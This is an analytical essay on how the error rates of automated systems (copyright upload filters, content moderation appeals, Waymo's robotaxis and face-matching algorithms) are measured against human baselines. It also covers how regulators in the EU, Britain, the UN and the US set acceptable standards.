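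In case C-401/19, decided in 2022, the Court upheld the rule but limited how platforms may apply it. It held that a filter would violate freedom of expression if it might block lawful uploads because it can't adequately distinguish them from unlawful ones. It also held that the law can't require platforms to block material if they would have to make their own legal assessment of whether it was unlawful. A filter can recognise a song, for instance, but it can't reliably tell whether a video that uses the song is a parody. Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, who advised the Court in the case, had said more explicitly that lawmakers treated blocking lawful content as more serious than letting some unlawful content through.

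Every filter makes some mistakes, and the judgment leaves open how many are too many. Germany's parliament had already partly answered this in 2021 with a law that presumes certain short extracts are lawful, such as up to 15 seconds of video or 160 characters of text. The user must combine the extract with other material and use less than half of the original work. Platforms generally have to leave these extracts up while they consider a complaint. Elected politicians thus set a threshold that platforms would otherwise have chosen themselves.

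This preference for leaving content up makes sense for copyright, where a false negative usually costs a rights holder money that a court can order somebody to repay, but it would be much harder to defend for death threats.

### Error rates and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may go wrong, but it sets no maximum error rate. The largest platforms must give these indicators for each official EU language, which can reveal, for example, that a filter works well in German but badly in Maltese. Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect their data using a standard template, which should make it harder for each company to choose its own way of counting.

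Online platforms, apart from small ones, must also let people appeal free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and can't let software alone decide the appeal. People who reported a post may appeal if the platform leaves it up. The woman in the intimate photograph therefore has a right to challenge a false negative, if she knows about the photograph and has reported it.

If the appeal fails, either side of such a dispute can go to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The service is cheap or free for users, but platforms don't have to follow the body's decisions. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, said in 2025 that it had overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so rulings. As with Michigan's fraud appeals, that figure is not the share of all decisions that were wrong. The Centre also often ruled for the user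 by default because the platform had not sent it the disputed content.

Internal appeals can instead make errors look rare, because innocent users who don't appeal go uncounted, like the benefit claimants who never cleared their names. Meta's 2024 error rate for child abuse material was 0.12%, or about 1,800 of 1.5 million removals. Users appealed only about 76,900 of those removals, and the other 95% were treated as correct. If half of wrongly accused users appealed and won, there were really 3,600 mistakes. If only one in ten did, there were 18,000, or 1.2% of removals. Someone accused of sharing child abuse images might well be too frightened or ashamed to appeal.

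People who are right can also lose their appeals. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram had broken the Act, partly because their appeal systems didn't let users explain themselves or submit evidence. Meta disagreed. If the Commission was right, some of the 75,100 unsuccessful appeals may have come from innocent people who had no way to show it. Reversals can overstate errors too, as when a platform restores a post because its rules have changed.

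Appeals are useful for spotting sudden changes, as the jump in YouTube's reversals in 2020 shows, but a random sample of removals measures the error rate much better because it includes removals that nobody appealed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes this method, in which reviewers recheck a sample of removed posts, sometimes in pairs, with a third person to settle disagreements. Meta organises these checks itself and may judge its own removals too leniently. An auditor could test for this by relabelling a few thousand of the same posts. A similar sample of posts that users reported and Meta left up would show how often Meta wrongly turns down people who asked for help.

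## Automated driving: how the human baseline is defined and measured

A robotaxi company can't repeat its trips with human drivers, so it compares its crash rate with that of people who made other trips in other cars. The human drivers' crash rate, called the human baseline, can vary severalfold depending on which drivers and streets it covers and how researchers count crashes.

### Four versions of the human driver

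The simplest baseline is the average driver's crash rate, which is total crashes divided by total miles driven. This rate includes driving by people who were drunk, half asleep or texting. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, points out that an automated vehicle with this crash rate would be "somewhere between drunk and sober". A stricter baseline includes only what Goodall calls model driving, the miles people drive while sober, rested, cautious and attentive.

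The careful and competent driver is a legal standard that describes how someone drives without specifying how often such a person crashes. In Britain, people whose driving falls below this standard already commit the offence of careless driving.

The American robotaxi operator Waymo also compares its software's ability to avoid collisions with that of an idealised driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". This driver is sober and looking at the hazard, as real people are only some of the time. Waymo says it can't easily work out a crash rate for NIEON, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

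Goodall estimated the gap between average and model driving from a study that recorded more than 3,500 American drivers over 30 million miles. Their age-adjusted crash rate was 20.2 per million miles, including low-speed bumps that did no damage. Model driving made up about 19% of their driving but 12% of their crashes, so its crash rate was about two-thirds of the average. The last column of the table compares an imaginary fleet, with 16 crashes per million miles, against several groups of drivers from the study.

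| Human drivers | Crashes per million miles | Imaginary fleet's crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20.2 | 21% fewer |
| Sober | 20.1 | 20% fewer |
| Sober, rested, cautious and attentive | 13.5 | 19% more |
| With a child in the back seat | 6.7 | More than twice as many |

Leaving out drunk drivers barely changes the crash rate, because they drive a small share of miles and most crashes are minor. Distraction explains most of the gap. For deaths, a sober baseline would be much stricter than the average, since drunk drivers are involved in about 30% of American road deaths. The last row suggests that model driving is not the best humans can do, though people with children on board may have fewer crashes because they travel at quieter times.

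A real fleet can also crash far less often than one human baseline and about as often as another. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied Waymo's driverless crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. In San Francisco, Waymo had 1.56 crashes per million miles, 35% fewer than the human average of 2.40. If model drivers there crash two-thirds as often as average, their rate would be 1.60, almost the same as Waymo's. In Phoenix, Waymo's rate was 1.10 and the human average was 4.63, so Waymo would be well below both baselines. The two-thirds figure is only a rough guide here because it comes from data that include trivial bumps.

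### How Britain chose

In January 2022, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on law reform, published a joint report on automated vehicles. They had consulted on three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer, overall, than the average human driver

All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The Commissions left the choice to the Secretary of State for Transport and recommended that the law require the minister to publish a standard. The Department for Transport describes this history in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026).

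How strict the second option is depends on how far the driver drives. Teoh and colleagues judged that a Waymo vehicle was the main contributor to five driverless crashes in 50 million miles, and possibly to five more. Read literally, the standard allows no such crashes, so Waymo would fail it despite easily beating the average driver. But someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 720,000 miles, so 50 million miles is about 70 driving lifetimes. Many people cause no crashes in a lifetime of driving, but few groups of 70 people would together cause as few as Waymo did.

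Later in 2022 the government proposed the careful and competent standard, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 made this the minimum. The minister must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Act lets the minister aim higher, but the draft principles of June 2026 propose matching those drivers, the lowest level it allows.

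The department argues that this is already a higher standard than the average driver, and that nobody has defined a measurable standard above it. It also worries that requirements stricter than international rules would slow approvals and so delay any reduction in crashes. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence warned that people might drive more aggressively around an overcautious car.

Some respondents thought the standard was unambitious for such capable machines and might reduce public acceptance. The department cites research by DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. The industry association ITS UK, however, supports the draft as "a strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

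The department's best argument is the one about delay. If automated vehicles crash much less often than human drivers, keeping them off the road also harms people. This argument is weaker for companies that already exceed the standard, since a higher one might not delay them much. The argument about definitions is poor, because the department admits that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either.

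### Judging behaviour instead of crashes

The draft lists behaviours in place of the missing definition. Its ten principles include controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to the weather. British officials have already adapted the framework used by driving examiners to assess automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, with a more specific human baseline of a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

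This approach lets officials assess a vehicle before it has driven millions of miles. But the department assumes that vehicles which behave carefully and competently will crash as rarely as careful and competent people, and it can't check this in advance. Human driving tests rely on a similar assumption, and people who have just passed still crash more than experienced drivers. The assumption is riskier for software, because an examiner can assume that a person who stops for pedestrians will recognise one in fancy dress, but would have to test whether a car does.

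Some people suggested a numerical standard instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department replied that British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term, that some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and that the minister has to decide before crash figures are available. Another suggestion was to match the safest few per cent of human drivers. Goodall explains that this would be hard to apply because a car that had to match the safest 10% could never crash. The study he used recorded only 1,148 crashes among 3,546 drivers, so at least two-thirds had none.

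Two of the draft principles matter especially to bystanders. Under the sixth, vehicles should improve road safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The replacement tram line that killed fewer passengers but more pedestrians would probably fail this test, although it passed the French one. The principle would still allow some increase in risk to a group, and someone will have to decide how much is disproportionate.

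Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers should use data sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. That would rule out the average driver as a baseline. However, very little mileage data exists for such a comparison, as Waymo's difficulty with NIEON shows. A developer may therefore find it easier to rely on behaviour alone.

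The standard is still a proposal. The consultation ran until September 2026, and the government intends to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*).

### International and American rules

On 24 June 2026, a week after Britain published its draft, a UN body adopted the international rules that the department wanted to match. They are the first global regulation for fully autonomous vehicles and take effect in January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to test their systems rigorously, submit to safety audits, monitor vehicles in use and record data. The draft regulation that Britain quoted required safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers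 also have to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, partly through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

The United States has no comparable federal standard. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order them to fix defects that pose an "unreasonable risk". States such as California issue their own permits, but when Goodall wrote in 2021, no state or federal rule banned automated vehicles for exceeding a set crash rate. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes, which helps the agency spot defects in vehicles already on the road.

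In July 2026 the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA has also written to developers about vehicles that cope badly at emergency scenes. It said that such scenes are not rare "edge cases", asked to hear the developers' solutions within the month, and said it would use its enforcement powers against companies that did not address significant safety concerns. Neither action specifies which human driver automated vehicles have to match.

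### Counting crashes on both sides

Even the average driver's crash rate is hard to compare with a robotaxi's, because companies report more of their crashes than people do. Until June 2025, American companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Human drivers usually have to report a crash only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't even then. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

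Waymo corrects for this by dividing the reported number of human injury crashes by 0.68, based on a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, its headline reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%. The 32% estimate is national, and reporting habits may differ between cities.

Teoh and colleagues lowered the robotaxi figure instead. They removed duplicates from 1,692 company reports filed between 2021 and 2024, then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, under human control or without a real crash. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159. Of these, 64 involved Waymo vehicles with no human driver on board, or 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same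 four urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. These judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" as a reportable crash, which could only raise Waymo's rate.

Researchers also have to measure the human crash rate by counting crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then hits someone else's car has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash per 200 miles. On American roads as a whole, counting crashes would understate the human rate by a little over 40%, giving 1.9 crashes per million miles instead of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

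### Which streets to compare

The choice of streets can matter even more. Waymo's taxis spend much of their time in busy areas, where people crash more often. Waymo therefore divides each city into small areas and gives the most weight to human crashes where its taxis drive most. Teoh and colleagues instead used each city's whole urban area, which for San Francisco includes Oakland and surrounding places. Both left out freeways. The table shows how adding Waymo's correction for unreported crashes changes their figures for human injury crashes.

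| Human injury crashes per million miles | Teoh and colleagues | With unreported crashes added | Waymo's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.12 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.88 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction accounts for almost all of the difference between the two studies. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is still more than three times the corrected figure for the wider area. The studies use somewhat different data, but most of that gap probably comes from the choice of streets. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 0.67 per million miles, 90% below its own baseline and 64% below the corrected figure.

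Waymo has the better argument, since a taxi that works in the middle of San Francisco should be compared with people who drive there. Its taxis do well against either baseline, but a reader who saw only the 90% figure would not know how much of it depended on where the human drivers in the baseline drove. Waymo also can't match the baseline to its taxis' driving in every respect. For instance, crash rates are higher late at night, but the available mileage data don't show when people drive.

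### What Waymo's record shows

In a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, Waymo found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had. Crashes that injured pedestrians were down 92%, and those that injured cyclists and those that injured motorcyclists were each down 82%. Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The expected numbers in the table are roughly how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

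| Injury crashes | Expected from average drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

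These figures include crashes that other people caused. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and in the smaller IIHS study, the Waymo vehicle was usually in front. In that study, Waymo's cars ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did.

The reduction also depends on crash severity. Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer crashes that someone would report to the police, and 81% fewer with injuries. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) changed its website to focus on the most severe outcomes, where its results look best. It has a good reason to do so, since these crashes do the most harm and are harder to leave unreported, and it still publishes data on minor collisions for download. The drawback is that severe crashes are rare, so although three is clearly far below 58, the total could double within a week.

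Pedestrian and cyclist totals are also small, and the baseline again depends on which streets it covers. Teoh and colleagues found one pedestrian crash where average drivers would have had about four, and three cyclist crashes where they would have had two or three. Neither result is conclusive. Waymo's true cyclist crash rate could have been 62% lower than the human rate or more than three times as high. At the human rates Teoh and colleagues used, average drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes and 14 cyclist crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, while Waymo estimates 93 and 65. The lower figures are surely too low, because they omit unreported crashes and cover suburbs where fewer people walk or cycle. Even so, the evidence that Waymo is safer for cyclists depends much more on Waymo's adjustments than the overall result does.

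Part of the reduction in injuries comes from having fewer people in the car. Robotaxis often drive empty between passengers, and 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS study had nobody inside. Of the crashes involving an empty Waymo, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% when someone was on board. Driving empty does prevent injuries to occupants, but it doesn't make the car any safer for a person crossing the road. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

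A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with those of human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the fact that Waymo's vehicles are newer than most explains little of the difference.

These rates are all per mile, but people who live near the roads care about the total. If people switch from trains and buses to robotaxis, the extra traffic could cancel out some of the safety gain. By Waymo's figures, a million robotaxi miles that replace human driving prevent 3.1 injury crashes, and a million additional miles cause 0.67. Injury crashes would therefore rise only if robotaxis added more than four and a half miles of traffic for every human-driven mile they replaced. That seems unlikely, though the threshold would be lower for a company with a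 higher crash rate.

### Why deaths are hard to compare

Deaths are rare enough that even hundreds of millions of miles may not settle the matter. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive without killing anyone to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same death rate, r, the chance that it drives m miles without a death is:

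e^(−r × m)

To be 95% confident that the fleet's rate is below r, this chance must be no more than 5%, which requires r × m to be at least about 3. The rule of thumb about injury-free miles comes from this calculation. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Britain's roads are safer, with roughly one death per 200 million miles, so the same test there would take more than 600 million miles.

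Those 275 million miles show only that the fleet is no worse than average, and a single death increases the distance required. A fleet that killed 20% fewer people than average would have to drive several billion miles before anyone could be confident of the difference.

Waymo has now driven almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, most of it since the start of 2025, but those miles include a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stationary vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the other vehicles. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, so it reports them together with serious injuries. That combined category contains three crashes, so at most three were fatal, unless another is uncounted because its police report is missing.

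The national death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's streets. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on the ordinary roads of the four urban areas, counting each driver separately. At that rate, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The table shows the probability that they would have done at least as well as Waymo by chance.

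| Fatal crashes involving Waymo | Chance that average drivers would have had no more |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

With one fatal crash, Waymo would pass the usual 5% significance test. With two it would narrowly miss, and with three there would be only fairly weak evidence that it is safer than the average driver. By this rough calculation, Waymo's record on deaths is promising but not yet conclusive. Testing it against a stricter baseline would take far more miles, because if sober, attentive drivers had half as many fatal crashes as average, they would still have a 20% chance of having no more than one over the same distance.

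These totals count a crash whether or not the robotaxi caused it. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Counting such cases is fair as long as the human figures include them too, and it means researchers don't have to decide who was to blame. But when a total is as low as two or three, one crash that no driver could have avoided can change the result.

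### One company's record

These comparisons all cover Waymo, because other operators publish little or no mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless vehicles run by Cruise, a General Motors company, but could not calculate its crash rate. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. A regulator therefore can't assume that a new company's cars will be safe because Waymo's are.

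Waymo's own record may not apply everywhere either. Its published comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas it covers gets much snow. The comparison also combines many versions of the software, so a new release could be worse without affecting the average for some time. Waymo says the comparison isn't meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough. The company decides that before each release, using acceptance criteria it sets itself.

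Teoh and colleagues recommend that the federal government require standardised mileage reports by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised vehicles. Until it does, if a company keeps its mileage private, no one else can calculate its crash rate.

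## Does being safer than people justify the remaining harm?

Suppose a robotaxi company publishes all its mileage, and its cars turn out to injure far fewer people than human drivers would have. The usual case for keeping them on the road goes like this:

1. People already impose a certain rate of harm on bystanders.
2. Society tolerates that rate.
3. The machine imposes a lower rate.
4. Replacing a greater harm with a smaller one is permissible.
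5. So putting the machine into use is permissible.

In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated driving held that governments could not justify licensing automated vehicles unless the vehicles promised to do less harm than human drivers. The commission made lower harm a requirement, whereas the argument above treats it as sufficient. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, and William Widen, a legal scholar, agree in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that lower harm is necessary but deny that it is sufficient.

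### What society tolerates

Tolerating a harm is different from approving of it. Governments prosecute drunk drivers and rebuild dangerous junctions, which suggests they don't approve of the present number of road deaths. People also seem to expect more from machines. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate self-driving cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. According to a student's notes on Koopman's 2023 talk, *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he also suggested a factor of 100, made up of a factor of ten for uncertainty about the cars' performance and another ten in case the risk shifted onto particular groups. Waymo's cars have about 5.6 times fewer injury crashes than average drivers, which would meet the lower threshold but fall far short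 of the higher one.

A defender can drop the claim about tolerance and argue that someone who thinks 39,000 American road deaths a year are a scandal should still prefer 20,000. This is a good reply, but it shows only that the machine is better than what it replaces, not that the remaining 20,000 deaths are acceptable or that the company may stop trying to prevent them.

Society also attaches conditions to human driving. Drivers must pass a test, and a court can take away their licence if they drive dangerously. Koopman notes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that licence points are hard to apply to a large number of vehicles that in effect have the same driver. If 3,000 robotaxis each run one red light in a year, a regulator could treat them as 3,000 drivers with one offence each, none of whom would lose a licence, or as one driver with 3,000 offences.

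But a company is in some ways easier to hold to account than a person. It records its trips and can't drive away unidentified after a crash. When California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, it stopped a whole driverless fleet at once, whereas no court can take all of a city's bad drivers off the road at once. This answers the objection where a regulator has such powers and is willing to use them.

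### Whether the machine really does less harm

A developer that picks its own human baseline can make almost any self-driving car look good. It can choose which drivers and streets to include, and it can take credit for equipment unrelated to its software. Suppose that, over the same distance, people have 100 crashes in older cars and 80 in new cars with automatic emergency braking, while the software has 90 in those new cars. The company can truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes, even though its software has 12.5% more crashes than people driving the same new cars.

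Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off. A risk subsidy could easily explain a claimed improvement of 10%, but it can't explain much of Waymo's result, because Waymo's injury claims were also 90% lower than those of people driving recent models.

Fewer injuries also don't prove fewer deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that it is too early to say automated vehicles have a lower rate of fatal crashes.

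A fleet's past record may also be a poor guide to its future because every car runs the same software. Koopman and Widen worry that a faulty update, or a power cut that disables traffic signals, could affect hundreds of cars at once. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis that each drove 50,000 miles a year would cover 5 billion miles. Human drivers would kill about 50 people over that distance, at one death per 100 million miles. If the robotaxis killed 25, they would save 25 lives a year. But if an update then raised their death rate to one per million miles, the fleet, driving nearly 14 million miles a day, would kill about 27 people in two days, more than it saves in a year.

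The same uniformity makes faults easier to fix, because a company can update every car but no one can correct every driver who looks at a phone. A company can also try new software on a few cars first. If only 1,000 of the robotaxis had received the bad update, they would have caused about one death a week, and the company could have withdrawn it after the first. The risk of fleet-wide faults is therefore a strong reason to regulate how companies release updates, but a much weaker reason to keep the cars off the road.

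### When total deaths fall and pedestrian deaths rise

Replacing a greater harm with a smaller one is easiest to defend when the same people bear both. Koopman imagines a case, which he doesn't expect to happen, in which robotaxis cut American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights.

In a hypothetical region of 10 million people, everyone walks the same amount. Eight million also travel by car, and the other 2 million only walk. Robotaxis replace all the human drivers.

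| | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in vehicles per year | 800 | 400 |
| Pedestrian deaths per year | 200 | 300 |
| All deaths per year | 1,000 | 700 |
| Yearly risk for people who ride and walk | 12 in 100,000 | 8 in 100,000 |
| Yearly risk for people who only walk | 2 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |

Most pedestrians are better off because they gain more safety as passengers than they lose on foot. But the 2 million who never ride get none of that benefit, and expected deaths among them rise from 40 to 60 a year. They are probably poorer, older or younger than average. This is a risk transfer, a change that lowers total harm while raising it for some group.

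The best defence of the robotaxis is that rejecting them would let 400 people die in order to save 100. The benefit here is people's lives, rather than the £5 that the fraud check saved everyone, so even a theory that refuses to add up small benefits might allow the change. An absolute ban on transferring risk would also forbid a fleet that saved 400 passengers and killed one extra pedestrian, which is hard to accept.

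But a regulator usually has options besides approving the fleet as it is or banning it. The robotaxis might be able to slow down near crossings, for example, which would bring pedestrian deaths back to 200 and add two minutes to the average trip. To keep its current speeds, the company would then have to justify 100 more deaths a year by pointing to shorter trips. Comparing the fleet only with human drivers leaves out the option of slowing down.

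The way engineers write the software can also transfer risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports that a car that minimises risk from its own perspective may increase the risk to other road users. A car that balanced everyone's risks reduced total traffic risk the most, but faced slightly higher risk itself.

Koopman would require "no substantive increase" in risk to any identifiable group of road users. He treats this as one of several conditions that a fleet must meet separately, so a very low death rate could not make up for failing it. He argues largely by predicting that the public will reject cars that fail such tests. That prediction is probably right, but the public can be wrong, and the stronger reason for the condition is that companies can often, at modest cost, avoid shifting risk onto such a group.

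### A good average and a negligent act

A robotaxi with an excellent record might still run a red light and kill someone. Koopman and Widen point out that courts judge a person's conduct in the particular case, so someone who has saved 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want the law to treat a computer driver the same way and hold the manufacturer responsible.

The defender can agree with all of this. A surgeon with the best survival rate in the country still has to pay damages for leaving a swab inside a patient, but that doesn't mean the surgeon should never have operated. Likewise, a low crash rate can justify putting self-driving cars on the road without excusing any particular crash.

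That reply works for an isolated mistake. It works less well once the company knows that its software makes the same mistake repeatedly, because leaving the fault in place is then a decision to put more people at risk. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, a 2020 blog post that shares its title with Fischhoff's study, the Bosch engineer Simon Burton describes a car that is too likely to misidentify road workers. The resulting crashes would barely affect the average, since most miles of motorway have no road workers. Burton argues that engineers still have a duty to reduce risks that more rigorous development could avoid. The comparison with human drivers gives them no reason to look for such risks once the total is low enough.

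### Robotaxis, buses and safer roads

Robotaxis compete with other ways of making travel safer. Koopman observes that a robotaxi only as safe as a human-driven car is more dangerous per passenger mile than public transport. He would therefore judge the transport system by deaths per person instead of deaths per mile. The National Academies expect personally owned autonomous vehicles to increase total driving, which could raise deaths per person even if each mile became safer.

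A city that spends £10 million on robotaxi lanes can't spend the same money on crossings or a night bus. If the crossings would save more lives, the fact that robotaxis are safer than human drivers is a poor reason to choose the lanes. This argument is much weaker when a private company pays for everything, because keeping its cars out wouldn't give the city money for crossings or buses. Some people also use robotaxis for trips they couldn't otherwise have made, and a count of deaths leaves out what those trips are worth to them.

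### RAND's case against waiting

Keeping a safer machine off the road also harms people. Kalra and Groves (2017) estimated how much in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, using a model that compares American road deaths in futures with and without automated vehicles. Users of the model supply the assumptions, including how much people drive, how quickly automated vehicles spread, how safe they are at first and how fast they improve. Kalra and Groves stress that the model doesn't predict any of these.

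They examined 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

| | Sell early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| First sold to consumers | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when first sold | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Reach 80% of miles driven | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Selling early saved more lives over the long term in every scenario, and in the near term in most of them.

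Very little of this benefit comes from the early cars. If cars that were 10% safer drove 5% of all miles, they would prevent about 200 of 40,000 yearly deaths. Cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of miles would prevent 28,800. Selling early saves more lives overall because it brings the second situation sooner, assuming that cars improve by driving on public roads in large numbers. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that cars could improve as quickly without widespread use.

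Waymo's record counts against that assumption. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers over 271 million miles, which is less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. So at least one developer has far exceeded a 10% improvement with a small fleet in a few cities. Waymo still needed public roads to do it, and a rule requiring near-perfection before any public driving might have stopped it. The evidence fits a policy of allowing small fleets early but setting a high standard for expansion, which is neither of RAND's two scenarios.

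A 10% standard would also have been almost impossible to enforce. Showing even a 20% reduction in deaths takes billions of miles of driving, so a regulator who approved cars for being 10% safer might have approved cars that were 10% worse. Kalra herself said there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

Delaying safer cars also does harm. If cars that cut deaths by 80% took over 1% of American driving, they would save about 310 lives a year. A regulator who held them back for a year without good reason would share responsibility for the deaths they would have prevented. The estimate assumes that deaths fall about as much as injuries, which Waymo can't yet show.

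Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman noted that Cruise had to shut down operations after its car dragged a pedestrian, even though Cruise claimed a dramatic safety advantage based on its data. The backlash ended Cruise's driverless service, but Waymo has driven most of its miles since then. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, Nuro, and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the research.

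### People and algorithms matching faces

Robotaxis do a job that people were already doing, so driving is a favourable case for the argument. Face matching looks favourable too, because people are surprisingly bad at recognising strangers. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual error rate at 10% to 20% under ideal conditions, even for people who do it professionally.

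An older experiment shows when algorithms caught up with the experts. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) had people and four algorithms judge whether the same difficult pairs of photographs showed one person or two. The score is the chance of rating a random same-person pair as more alike than a random pair of different people, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

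| People | Median score | Algorithm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 0.93 | Best from 2017 | 0.96 |
| Face reviewers, with less rigorous methods | 0.87 | Another from 2017 | 0.85 |
| Untrained people with exceptional ability | 0.83 | – | – |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | From 2016 | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 | From 2015 | 0.68 |

Individual scores varied so much that each of the three specialist groups included someone who scored below the typical student, so "as good as a trained examiner" could describe almost any level of skill. A later study, *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, found that untrained people with exceptional ability scored 97% on a similar test, examiners 90% and students 82%. When they had to pick a face from a list of candidates, their scores fell to 76%, 69% and 46%.

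Algorithms have since moved further ahead of people, at least on good photographs. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) report that modern systems can miss fewer than 1% of true matches while wrongly matching fewer than one in a million pairs of different people.

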